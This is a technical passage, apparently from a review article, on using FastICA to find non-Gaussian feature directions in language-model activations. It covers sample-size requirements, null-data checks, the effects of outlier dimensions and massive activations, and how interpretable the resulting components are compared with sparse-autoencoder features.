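A random starting direction has an overlap (cosine similarity) of about 1/√d with the hidden source's direction, which is 0.036 for d = 768. If the current overlap is α and the source's excess kurtosis is k, one FastICA step with the kurtosis contrast pulls the direction towards the source by an amount proportional to kα³. To achieve this, FastICA subtracts the part of the average over the data that points along the current direction. Ricci and colleagues show that without this subtraction, even unlimited data would not give a useful first step.

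In a finite sample each step also has a random error, of length about √(6d/n). As long as the error is much larger than the pull, the overlap after one step is roughly

|k|α³ / √(6d/n).

If the overlap α starts at 1/√d, it reaches order 1 after one step only when n is of order d⁴. With fewer than about d³ samples the overlap doesn't grow, and between d³ and d⁴ it grows slowly. Ricci and colleagues proved this pattern for the first step. In their simulations, FastICA stayed at the overlap of a random direction when n was d², recovered the source slowly and erratically when n was slightly above d³, and recovered it within a few steps when n was d⁴.

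| Method | Samples needed, in order of magnitude | For d = 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d | 768 |
| Gradient descent on a smoothed contrast | d² | 590,000 |
| Ordinary stochastic gradient descent | d³ | 453 million |
| FastICA | d⁴ | 348 billion |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so only differences in scale are meaningful. Exhaustive search takes exponential time, and fast algorithms are expected to need at least d² samples. The smoothed method reaches d² by averaging the contrast over directions far from the current one, where the signal is easier to detect. Smoothing helps with kurtosis but not with log-cosh, and Ricci and colleagues note that choosing the right contrast requires knowledge of the data that is unavailable in practice. With the initialization that Auddy and Yuan proposed, FastICA also needs only d² samples.

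FastICA needed less data on real images than the theory predicts. On small patches from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it made no progress with 2d patches, but with 2d² patches it found a non-Gaussian direction from the start. Skewness cannot be the reason, because Ricci and colleagues used symmetric contrasts, which do not respond to it. Heavy tails are not enough to explain the result either, since simulations with a Laplace source followed the theory, though with larger fluctuations. Ricci and colleagues think the images are much more non-Gaussian than their model.

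### Does the d⁴ law apply to language models?

FastICA could need far fewer than 348 billion samples to find a rare feature in GPT-2 Small. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens with Gaussian strength has an excess kurtosis of 297, while the hidden source in the main example has one between −2 and 0. By the formula above, the overlap starts to grow when n exceeds about 6d/(k²α⁴), so the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the kurtosis. For a typical start in 768 dimensions, it is about 680 million when |k| = 2 and about 31,000 when k = 297. With a million tokens, the first step would raise the overlap with the rare feature from 0.036 to about 0.2, and the second would bring it close to 1.

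Having many features also helps, because a random start will be closer to some than to others. If all 768 perpendicular directions carry such features, the closest one typically has an overlap of 0.12 with the start, about 3.3 times the typical value. Pull grows with the cube of the overlap, so the closest feature's pull is about 36 times as strong as it would be at the typical overlap. The other features pull too, but cubing the overlaps increases the closest one's advantage.

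Superposition makes the search even harder. In the tenfold example, a feature contributes only about 3 to the excess kurtosis along its own direction. The closest of the 7,680 features has an overlap of about 0.14 with a random start, and by the same formula it takes about 1.3 million tokens before that overlap grows. These estimates are rough, and Ricci and colleagues leave the case of several non-Gaussian directions to future work. The estimates suggest that a million tokens are plenty for features that stand out as strongly as "after" in GPT-2 Small, and barely enough for features heavily diluted by superposition.

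### Searching a smaller space

One way to reduce noise caused by high dimensionality is to search fewer dimensions. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, keeping 100 of 768 dimensions lowers the excess kurtosis along a direction through one token from 59 to 1. But it is hard to know which dimensions to keep.

Grozavescu and Girolami (2026) studied this in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* for searches that minimise kurtosis, which look for two-peaked distributions. In their model, the signal lies in a small subspace and everything perpendicular to it is independent Gaussian noise. If the sample size n is even and the noise has at least n − 1 dimensions, some direction within the noise always gives half of the sample a score of +1 and the other half −1. The sample excess kurtosis along that direction is −2, the lowest possible value, although the true value is 0. False minima appear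 with well under n − 1 noise dimensions and get deeper as the number of dimensions grows.

Restricting the search to the true signal subspace removes these false minima and keeps the true minimum, because mixing Gaussian noise into a direction only brings its kurtosis closer to zero. The same argument applies to a search for the highest kurtosis if some direction in the subspace has positive kurtosis. A sufficient number of samples is then proportional to the dimension searched divided by the square of the kurtosis, up to logarithmic factors and model constants.

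The bound suggests that the minimum signal strength a search can detect grows as the eighth root of the search dimension. In experiments with 2 to 32 dimensions, it grew faster, with an exponent of 0.325 instead of 0.125. At the measured exponent, going from 32 dimensions to 4 would let the search detect signals about half as strong, whereas the bound predicts that the minimum strength would fall by only 23%. The range of dimensions was too narrow to tell whether the true relation is a power law.

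In practice one has to estimate the subspace, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). Grozavescu and Girolami compared the minimum signal strength at which PCA succeeds with the minimum for a search in the true subspace. With n samples in p dimensions, the ratio of the search's minimum to PCA's should grow as (n/p²)^(1/8), and they measured an exponent of 0.156 (95% interval 0.118 to 0.174). When n was far below p², PCA needed the stronger signal. With 4,096 samples in 1,024 dimensions, it needed a signal 2.4 times as strong as the search did. With 262,144 samples in 128 dimensions, the search needed a signal about 1.6 times as strong as PCA did. The point where the two minimums are equal moved by up to two orders of magnitude when they changed the model, so it can't be used as a rule for choosing a sample size.

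Their comparison also assumes that the signal adds noticeable variance, but a feature of a language model can have very high kurtosis while contributing little to the variance. Keeping only the leading principal components would then discard the feature before the search begins.

### Held-out tokens and null data

The simplest test of a direction is to measure its kurtosis on a second sample of tokens that were not used to find it, keeping the mean and whitening matrix from the first sample. In Gaussian noise, the kurtosis of a direction through a single token then falls to about zero, whether it was 0.59 or 59 on the first sample. The two samples should contain different documents, because tokens in the same document resemble one another and a bump caused by that resemblance can otherwise survive the test.

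A real feature should keep its kurtosis on held-out tokens, but the estimate may be imprecise. A source that is active on 1% of tokens with Gaussian strength has an excess kurtosis of 297, and an estimate from 10,000 held-out tokens has a standard error of about 57. A feature that is active on only one token in 100,000 has a 90% chance of not occurring in that sample. Its measured kurtosis would then drop as it does for a chance direction, so the held-out sample must be large enough for the feature to recur.

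Grozavescu and Girolami stress that splitting the sample reveals a failed search but does not fix it. Rejecting a direction doesn't show where a better one lies, and the split leaves less data for the search.

Null data show how high the kurtosis would be if the activations contained no features. The researcher generates as many Gaussian vectors as there are tokens, with the same mean and covariance as the activations, and runs the whole procedure on them, with the same preprocessing, contrast and number of restarts. The researcher then compares the highest kurtosis from this run with the highest from the real data. Under the null model, the probability that the real data give a higher value than all of 99 such runs is at most 1 in 100. Matching the covariance makes no difference if the procedure whitens fully, but it matters if the procedure drops some principal components or divides each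 activation by its length.

One weakness of Gaussian null data is that their vectors all have nearly the same length. Varying lengths alone can give every direction a high kurtosis, as in the elliptical example, and they also enlarge the spikes. A token whose whitened activation is ten times as long as usual contributes 10,000 times as much to the average fourth power, so the direction through it has an excess kurtosis of about 5,900 in a sample of a million. Real activations with a few long vectors would easily produce higher kurtosis than Gaussian null data, even if their directions were completely random.

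A stricter null keeps the length of every whitened activation and replaces its direction by a random one. If r is the length of a whitened activation, the expected excess kurtosis along any fixed direction is

κ = 3 · (d/(d + 2)) · E[r⁴]/(E[r²])² − 3.

This is 73.5 for the lengths in the elliptical example and nearly zero when all lengths are equal. Running the full search on such data shows how much higher the search can push the value by chance. If a component's kurtosis clearly exceeds that result, the lengths alone do not explain it, so the activations must point in some directions more often than others. The test can be too strict because a strong feature lengthens the activations in which it occurs, and the null data keep that extra length.

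Both kinds of null data treat tokens as independent, so they don't account for bumps. To account for them, one can rotate the whitened activations at random, using the same rotation for all tokens in a document and a new one for each document. This preserves the activations' lengths and the angles between tokens in the same document, but removes any direction that documents share. If a component's kurtosis also exceeds what this null data produces, it comes from a pattern that recurs across documents.

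## When does high kurtosis only reflect outlier dimensions or a few extreme tokens?

Real activations differ from Gaussian null data partly for reasons that have little to do with features. In most language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the others on nearly every token, and a few tokens have enormous values at one or two coordinates. Papers about these outliers report kurtosis in the hundreds or thousands, but this is usually a different kurtosis from the one ICA maximises.

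### Three quantities called kurtosis

The activations at one layer form a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. The kurtosis discussed so far is token kurtosis, the kurtosis of all tokens' scores along one direction. Research on outliers mostly uses coordinate kurtosis, the kurtosis of the entries in each row, averaged over rows. Some researchers also calculate direction kurtosis, the kurtosis of the entries of a learned dictionary direction, which is computed without activations. It is high when the direction lies along a few coordinates.

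In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) proposed coordinate kurtosis as a test for a privileged basis, a set of coordinate axes whose statistics differ from those of other directions. Without a privileged basis, each feature should lie along a random direction. The entries of a random direction behave like draws from a Gaussian, as do the entries of a sum of such directions, so the entries of an activation should have a kurtosis of 3 (papers on coordinate kurtosis mostly do not subtract 3). In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues applied one random rotation to the same activations. The rotation leaves token kurtosis unchanged, because every direction rotates with the data.

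A simple model from Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, shows how far the two can diverge. Each activation is

x = αe + z,

where e is one coordinate axis, α is a large constant and z has independent standard Gaussian entries. With α = 100 and 768 coordinates, one entry near 100 stands out among 767 ordinary ones, and the coordinate kurtosis is about 660. Across tokens, however, the data are just a Gaussian cloud shifted by a constant. The excess token kurtosis is zero in every direction, so ICA has nothing to find. A source that is active on 1% of tokens and has a random writing direction is the opposite case, with an excess token kurtosis of 297 but a coordinate kurtosis of about 3.

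In this model, coordinate kurtosis grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, so a wider network can have a higher value even if its features are no different. Definitions of coordinate kurtosis also vary. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) takes the root mean square of each coordinate over all tokens, then compares these values across coordinates. The resulting measure ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to the number of coordinates, when one dominates.

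### Large coordinates and extreme tokens

Outlier dimensions became a research topic with BERT, an early Google language model. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al., 2021) found two in BERT-base, dimensions 308 and 381 of 768, where up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values. Zeroing the 48 parameters that scale and shift these two dimensions raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing 48 randomly chosen parameters of the same kind raised it only to 2.31.

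Newer models also have outlier dimensions. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It counted a dimension as an outlier if its median size across inputs was among the largest 1% of all values, and found between 4 and 38 per model, out of several thousand. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) examined attention weights instead of activations. Dimensions 308 and 381 of BERT-base also stood out in the weights, and in Llama 2 7B, 54 dimensions each stood out in at least three layers.

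Massive activations are more extreme but affect only a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed every vocabulary item at the start of a text in seven Llama and Qwen models (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*). More than 98% of the items produced a massive activation there, but they rarely did at later positions. Delimiters such as full stops and newlines can also produce massive activations. The extreme values appear in one or two early blocks and persist through the middle layers until late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. Several coordinates spike together in nearly fixed ratios.

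Sun and colleagues explain the role of position through attention. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns its vector towards a trigger direction, and a feedforward block then roughly squares the component along that direction. Their derivation assumes that the block's nonlinearity hardly changes its input. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found this approximately true in only one of six models, and traced the trigger to a single input coordinate. In Llama 3.2 1B this is coordinate 894, which was 8.8 on the first token of one test sequence while all other coordinates stayed below 2. When they fed random vectors into the block, moving the largest entry to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742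 did not.

A massive activation also makes the whole vector long. In a 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 model that Kaul and colleagues trained, the largest entry averaged about 56,800 on the first token and 7,050 on other tokens. Image models also have tokens with unusually long vectors. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) describes a remedy in which extra "register" tokens absorb the massive activations.

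### What causes the outliers?

One explanation for outlier dimensions is token frequency. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* that BERT's values at these dimensions are larger for tokens that were common in the training data. They found no outliers in two transformers trained on proteins and audio, and suggest that the small vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens may be the reason. Macocco and colleagues connect last-layer outliers to the frequency of the predicted token. When they kept only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B and set the rest to zero, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 inputs. Removing the outlier dimensions instead made Pythia-12B predict frequent words less often, but made BERT predict them more often. Frequency may therefore explain what some outliers do, but not why they lie along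 single coordinates.

The Adam optimiser is a better candidate for the cause of outlier dimensions. It scales each parameter's update using a running average of that parameter's squared gradients, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam after ruling out other causes. Outliers persisted when they made the normalisation layers independent of the axes, and rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, which is evidence against rounding errors as the cause. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers' computations. The loss did not change and coordinate kurtosis in the residual stream was about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the axes the layers used. When each layer had its own rotation, the tails almost vanished.

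Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested directly whether Adam causes the high kurtosis, using a model with 12 million parameters. Excess coordinate kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam. It stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no preferred axes, though SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. In a larger model, Kaul and colleagues measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and 3 to 5 with SGD.

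Adam does not explain why the first token is so extreme. Each attention head must divide a fixed total of attention among the available tokens. When no token is relevant, most of the attention often goes to the first one, which researchers call an attention sink. Kaul and colleagues replaced the attention formula with "softmax-1", which lets a head give little attention to every token. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients onto random axes, computes Adam's averages there and rotates the update back. The table shows coordinate kurtosis and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, for GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters.

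| Training | First token | Other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 514.9 | 141.5 | 22.9 |
| softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 22.7 |
| OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 23.1 |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 22.8 |

Changing attention mainly affects the first token and changing the optimiser mainly affects the other tokens, so the two kinds of outlier have partly separate causes. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, making both changes lowered the first token's kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without harming predictions.

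Normalisation also affects how extreme activations become. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters and found that extra normalisation reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92. Perplexity and the share of attention sinks stayed about the same, so sinks do not require massive activations. He and colleagues removed the usual normalisation layers, compensated for their effect on training, and lowered coordinate kurtosis by up to four orders of magnitude. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reports that another architecture achieved a similar reduction relative to a Llama baseline. Changing the optimiser does not always reduce kurtosis as much. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found only small differences in activation kurtosis between Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four of eight benchmarks and slightly higher on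 two.

Coordinate kurtosis can fall while the large component remains. In the model with one shared rotation, the component had only turned away from the axes of the residual stream, and ICA could still find it. The same may be partly true of OrthoAdam. With both changes in place, the largest entry on tokens after the first in the 130-million-parameter model fell from 1,015 to 262. Randomly rotating a 768-dimensional vector with a single nonzero entry of 1,015 would reduce its largest entry further, to about 120, so these vectors may be as long as before.

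### How extreme values dominate a contrast

An outlier dimension that is equally large on every token does not affect ICA, because centring removes the constant, but values that are extreme on only a few tokens do affect it. For example, if 1,000 scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and one of them is 10, that score alone adds 10,000/1,000 = 10 to the average fourth power. The excess kurtosis is therefore at least 7, whatever the other 999 scores are.

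The log-cosh contrast grows only linearly for large scores, so extreme values affect it less than they affect kurtosis, but they can still distort it. The table compares a Laplace distribution with 1,000 scores that are Gaussian apart from one extreme value. The total variance is 1 in each case.

| Scores | Excess kurtosis | Average log-cosh, distance below the Gaussian value |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 3 | 0.036 |
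| One value of 10 | 9.4 | 0.021 |
| One value of 30 | 807 | 0.30 |

Kurtosis ranks a single value of 10 above the Laplace source, while log-cosh ranks it below. If the value is 30, log-cosh also ranks it above. That value accounts for 90% of the variance, so scaling the total variance to 1 shrinks the other 999 scores towards zero. By log-cosh, the result is almost as non-Gaussian as a source that is active on 1% of tokens, whose log-cosh value is 0.302 below the Gaussian value.

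A direction that depends on one extreme token disappears on held-out text, but one that depends on massive activations does not, because they recur in every text. If a researcher splits the data into contexts of 1,024 tokens and only the first token of each has the massive activation, the direction is an on–off feature with p = 1/1,024. By the earlier formula, its excess kurtosis is about 1,019, more than three times that of the component for "after" in GPT-2 Small. With contexts of 128 tokens it would be about 123, so the value depends on the context length and hardly at all on the content of the text.

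### What the usual remedies repair and discard

Whitening stops an outlier dimension with Gaussian variation from standing out, but it also enlarges low-variance directions that may contain only noise. It does not remove massive activations, which distort the covariance matrix that whitening relies on. For example, a value of 400 on one token in 1,024 adds about 156 to the variance of its coordinate. If ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of 1 at that coordinate, scaling the coordinate to variance 1 reduces their standard deviation to 0.08.

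Row normalisation prevents long vectors from dominating the averages, and Liu and Han report that it helps FastICA converge. In the elliptical example, it lowers the excess kurtosis from 73.5 to nearly zero. But tokens with massive activations still point the same way after normalisation. If ordinary activations are spread evenly over 768 dimensions, excess kurtosis along the first-token direction falls from 1,019 but is still about 186.

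Dividing each activation vector by its length discards the information in the lengths. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, found in 18 models that behaviour depends on the direction of activations rather than their magnitude, which suggests that the loss is small. Length still has some effect, because the same update turns a long vector less than a short one. Dividing by length can also create dependence between coordinates. If one outlier dimension makes up most of each vector's length, its fluctuations spread to every other coordinate. Removing the mean or that dimension before dividing avoids this.

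Clipping, which replaces every score beyond a limit with the limit, also weakens rare features. In the earlier illustration of the "after" component, the score reached 22.5 at one position in 850. Clipping at 10 would lower the component's excess kurtosis from 298 to about 42. Clipping the raw coordinates is worse, because it changes the vectors' directions and the data are no longer a linear mixture of the sources.

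Heavy-tailed ICA handles extreme values within the ICA model. Anderson, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Heavy-tailed Independent Component Analysis*, proved that an efficient algorithm can recover sources with infinite variance, as long as each has a finite moment of order slightly above one. Their follow-up, *Heavy-Tailed Analogues of the Covariance Matrix for ICA* (2017), made the approach practical. It replaces the usual whitening with a version that first pulls distant points inwards. It then applies Gaussian damping, which keeps each sample x with probability exp(−‖x‖²/R²), with R chosen so that about a quarter of the samples are dropped. After whitening, this probability factors into one term per source, so independent sources stay independent. Row normalisation does not preserve independence, because it divides all the sources in a sample by the same random number.

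In simulations with 3 and 10 sources, where one or two sources had infinite variance, damping reduced the errors of FastICA with both the fourth-power and the log-cosh contrast. When all the sources had equally heavy tails, FastICA did better without damping.

Damping may be less useful for language models. It would almost certainly discard a lone token with a whitened length in the hundreds. But the first token of a 1,024-token context has a whitened score of about 32, which only raises its squared length from about 770 to 1,790 in 768 dimensions. If damping keeps 75% of ordinary tokens, it keeps about 51% of first tokens. Because first tokens become rarer without disappearing, the excess kurtosis along their direction rises to about 1,500. Leaving out the first token of every context is simpler and more effective, though it discards whatever the model represents there.

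### Signs that a component reflects outliers

A component's writing direction may lie along one coordinate. In 768 dimensions, the largest entry of a random direction usually accounts for about 1.4% of its squared length, so a share above one half is unusually large. Direction kurtosis also measures this concentration, and is about 3 for a random direction and close to 768 for a single axis. Massive activations often involve several coordinates, so one should check the few largest entries. Alignment with the axes is only a warning sign, because Adam may also align ordinary features with them. A lack of alignment proves little in a model trained with rotations.

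The positions of the top-scoring tokens are more informative. If they are nearly all first tokens, full stops or newlines, the researcher can repeat the analysis with a different context length. A first-token component's kurtosis should change roughly in proportion to the context length, while a word feature's should stay about the same.

A third test removes the 0.1% of tokens with the largest absolute scores. In contexts of 1,024 tokens, this removes every first token, and the high kurtosis along their direction disappears. The kurtosis of a source that is active on 1% of tokens with Gaussian strength falls only from 297 to about 240. But the kurtosis would also collapse for a word that occurs once in 2,000 tokens, so if it collapses, one has to read the removed tokens in context and check whether they share a word or meaning, or only a position.

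### If outliers are artefacts, why does removing them harm the model?

The main argument against dismissing outlier dimensions is that removing them damages the model. When Macocco and colleagues set the 38 outlier dimensions of Qwen-14B to zero, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 49.9% to 32.2%. Removing the same number of random dimensions never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points in any of their models. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions contribute about as much to predicting the common words they make more likely as the other 5,084 dimensions combined.

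This is good evidence that several trained models use these dimensions, but large activations alone don't show that a model uses a dimension. OPT-13B has the most extreme outlier dimensions of the eight models relative to its other activations, but their effects on the output nearly cancel out, and removing them lowered accuracy only from 42.7% to 42.5%.

A model can also depend on outliers that a different training run would not have produced. In BERT-base, zeroing both outlier dimensions after fine-tuning on a task lowered performance by up to 44 points. Zeroing them before fine-tuning lowered it by at most 2.9 points, so the model could learn to work without them. Models trained with softmax-1 and OrthoAdam predict as well as standard ones, with far smaller outliers.

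Setting a value to zero also tests something different from what ICA measures. If a coordinate is always near 400, later layers never received a zero there in training, so the model may fail even if the small variations around 400 carry no information. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* cites earlier experiments in which removing massive activations broke models but replacing them with their mean could preserve their function, which suggests that they act largely as constants. Because ICA subtracts the overall mean and analyses the remaining variation, a fairer test of a component replaces its scores with their average. For a first-token component, the average should be taken over first tokens only, because the average over all tokens is close to zero and would remove the constant again.

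## What has ICA found in language models?

Researchers first applied ICA to language through word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) gave three people a word intruder test, which hides one unrelated word among words that score high on a component. If people can spot the intruder, the other words presumably have something in common. The participants spotted it more often with ICA components than with the original coordinates of word2vec, a common type of embedding. Usually only one end of a component had a recognisable meaning.

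*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) showed that a few interpretable ICA axes are enough to describe each embedding. Similar axes appeared in different languages, in embeddings from different algorithms, and in image embeddings.

### ICA as a baseline for sparse autoencoders

Researchers have applied ICA to the internal activations of language models mainly as a baseline. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared SAE directions with those from ICA, principal component analysis and random choice. They scored each direction's interpretability automatically. GPT-4 wrote a description of the direction based on text where it was strongly active, and GPT-3.5 used that description to predict the direction's activity on other text. The score was the correlation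 between predicted and actual activity.

In the early layers of Pythia-70M, a small model with 512-dimensional activations, SAE directions scored far higher than all the alternatives. Their advantage shrank with depth, and ICA, the best of the alternatives, roughly matched the SAE in layer 4.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured how statistical properties of SAE features correlate with their interpretability scores. The correlation for kurtosis is 0.24 in their text but 0.15 in their table, so kurtosis accounts for only 2% to 6% of the variation in scores. The correlation for variance was 0.02. They suggest that interference from many other features is roughly Gaussian, so heavy tails would distinguish a real feature from it.

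The scoring method may explain part of this weak correlation. The feature was highly active on half of the test passages, and the other half were random. A heavy-tailed feature's activity differs more between the two halves, which may make it easier to predict.

### Getting FastICA to converge

Liu and Han argue that such comparisons underestimated ICA because Cunningham and colleagues used a standard, unoptimised version of FastICA. Their June 2026 study applied an improved version to GPT-2 Small, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base, but did not repeat the Pythia comparison. For each layer, they recorded residual-stream activations at one million random token positions in Pile-10k, a sample of web pages, code, papers and other documents, with each document cut to 1,024 tokens. They also ran ICA on each model's token embeddings, which contain no information from the surrounding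 text.

FastICA normally stops when every component has almost stopped moving, so one oscillating component is enough to make a layer fail even if the other 767 have settled. Liu and Han divided each activation by its length, which reduces the effect of extreme tokens. If the strict stopping rule still failed, they accepted the layer when 95% of the components had settled and marked the rest as unstable. If that failed too, they halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16.

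The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers converged with all 768 components.

| Tokens | Raw, strict rule | Raw, relaxed rule | Normalised, strict rule | Normalised, relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

With a million tokens, normalisation raised the number of layers that converged under the strict rule from 2 to 8, but it made no difference with 100,000. Convergence means only that the directions have stopped moving. Under the strict rule, more normalised layers converged with 1,000 tokens than with a million, but 1,000 points in 768 dimensions contain strongly non-Gaussian directions even when the points are pure noise.

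When the number of components is halved, FastICA usually keeps only the leading principal components, which removes features with little variance before the search begins. This probably affected most of Gemma's layers. Liu and Han later drew a random sample of components for labelling, and none of the 47 from Gemma's residual stream is numbered above 890, although a full set would run to 2,304.

*ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* (2026), a later release of the Gemma fits, includes all 2,304 components in every layer, each after 50 iterations. It does not indicate which components had converged.

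### How non-Gaussian are the components?

In all three models, ICA components had higher excess kurtosis than SAE directions or random directions. In a random sample of 150 components, 50 per model, the median excess kurtosis is about 24 in GPT-2 Small, 17 in Gemma and 22 in Qwen. The component for "after" is far from typical, since its excess kurtosis of 298 is the highest in the sample.

Some of ICA's lead over SAEs may come from how Liu and Han projected the activations. They used ICA's reading directions but the SAEs' decoder directions, which are writing directions, and projections onto writing directions also pick up some of the other sources. In the earlier two-dimensional example, if both sources have an excess kurtosis of 297, projecting onto the first source's reading direction also gives 297, but projecting onto its writing direction gives only 181. This does not affect the comparison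 with random directions.

Liu and Han also measured kurtosis on the corpus they used to fit ICA, and they report no check on held-out text. The release of the Gemma fits lists 5.3 million available tokens, and the fit used only one million. The rest could have been used for such a check, though a good one would use separate documents.

Chance is unlikely to explain most of the excess kurtosis values. In a million tokens of noise with the same number of dimensions as the model's activations, a direction pointing at one token's activation has an excess kurtosis of about 0.59 for GPT-2 Small and 5.3 for Gemma. In the random sample, 49 of the 50 GPT-2 components have an excess kurtosis of at least 3.0, and 41 of the 47 from Gemma's residual stream are above 5.3. The noise figures assume that all whitened activations have similar lengths. Row normalisation before whitening makes this more likely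 but does not guarantee it.

### Can people label them?

Liu and Han had expert annotators label these 150 components. An annotator read the passages on which a component scored highest, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences that should or should not activate the component. To test a GPT-2 component labelled "gaming language", an annotator wrote that if the tank does not kite during the second phase, the healers get overwhelmed by the damage. The component scored 16.4 on the word "by", compared with −0.3 at the same point in a similar sentence about a manager who does not delegate.

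The annotators gave 127 labels with high confidence, 8 with medium and 7 with low, and found no clear label for the other 8 components. Most labels described words, short phrases or spelling, such as "very", a semicolon or the letter Z. Others described whole topics, or patterns such as a reference back to one of two alternatives.

A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new sentences. The evidence fully supported 121 of them and partly supported 6. Many labels became narrower. For example, "Scientific research, citation" was narrowed to the full stop that ends a title in a reference list. The component scored −16.0 on a reference to the paper *Attention Is All You Need*, but 0.1 when the same facts appeared in an ordinary sentence.

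The new sentences are also a partial held-out check, because a direction whose kurtosis came from a few tokens in the fitting data would not be expected to respond to a new sentence about healers and tanks. But the annotators wrote these sentences themselves, and the second expert saw the first label before testing it. The software also showed annotators each component's kurtosis during labelling.

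The list of labels can be sorted by kurtosis:

| Excess kurtosis | Components | High confidence | No clear label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or less | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Between 1.2 and 10 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| 10 or more | 114 | 104 | 2 |

Components with almost no excess kurtosis were hard to label. Above that level, more kurtosis made little difference. In the middle-kurtosis group, 85% of components received high-confidence labels, compared with 91% in the top group. Kurtosis may therefore be more useful for discarding nearly Gaussian components than for ranking the others.

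The main gap in this evidence is that nobody labelled random directions using the same procedure. A determined annotator can find a pattern in almost any list of top passages, and without a control we cannot tell how often that happened. We have reason to expect a high baseline. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built an SAE with random weights that was active as often as a trained one. Its automatic labels scored 0.694, against 0.790 for the trained SAE. Human annotators who write their own counterexamples apply a stricter test, but we do not know how much stricter.

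A component's label also only partly describes a token, because many components are active on each one. Liu and Han traced the word "bank" through a paragraph that uses it twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. No single component separates the two senses. At the embedding layer, all four occurrences have identical components, including "bank, mortgage" and "letter B". In later layers of GPT-2 Small, the first riverbank occurrence activates components for water, body movement and places. The second still activates "financial" and "investment", because the words that would reveal its meaning come later in the text and the model has not yet processed them.

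### Why high kurtosis goes with short context

Liu and Han measured how much preceding text each component needs to become active. They took the tokens on which a component was most active, usually about 20, and reran the model on only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to eleven. For each token, they recorded the shortest passage that put the component back among the 15 strongest, with the same sign. The average length of these passages, in tokens, is the component's effective receptive field. It is 1.0 for the "after" component, which needs only the word itself, 3.2 for the "gaming language" component, and 7.7 for a component that responds to repeated section headers.

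Components with higher kurtosis tended to have smaller receptive fields, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Liu and Han use this to explain the earlier link between kurtosis and interpretability scores. A component triggered by a single word is easy to label because that word appears in every top passage. Both people and language models have more trouble finding a trigger that is spread over a paragraph.

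This suggests that kurtosis may favour features that are easy to label over those that matter. In the sample, "any" has an excess kurtosis of 194 and "very" has 129, while "immigration policy discussion" has 6.3 and "accusation of bad behaviour" has 4.3. A researcher who inspected components from highest to lowest kurtosis would see components for common words and punctuation long before these topics, although the topics may be more relevant to how the model treats people.

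Rarity could explain some of the difference. A topic can stay active over a whole passage, and a source's excess kurtosis falls as the source becomes more common, regardless of how later layers use it.

The correlation is only moderate, with clear exceptions. A Gemma component for citation markers has an excess kurtosis of 94 and a receptive field of 7.5. A Qwen component with an excess kurtosis of 184 seems to respond to a memorised string of code, and often needed more than the eleven tokens tested.

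The way Liu and Han measured the receptive field may also produce part of the correlation. All components have scores with variance 1, so those with high kurtosis reach much larger values when active. In the test sentences for GPT-2 Small, a score of about 2 was enough for 14th place on one token. The "after" component scores about 22, so it could lose nine-tenths of its activity on a shortened text and probably still count as recovered, while a component that peaks at 7 would have to keep more than a quarter of its activity. A fairer measure would be the amount of text needed to restore half of each component's original score.

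### What the benchmarks measure

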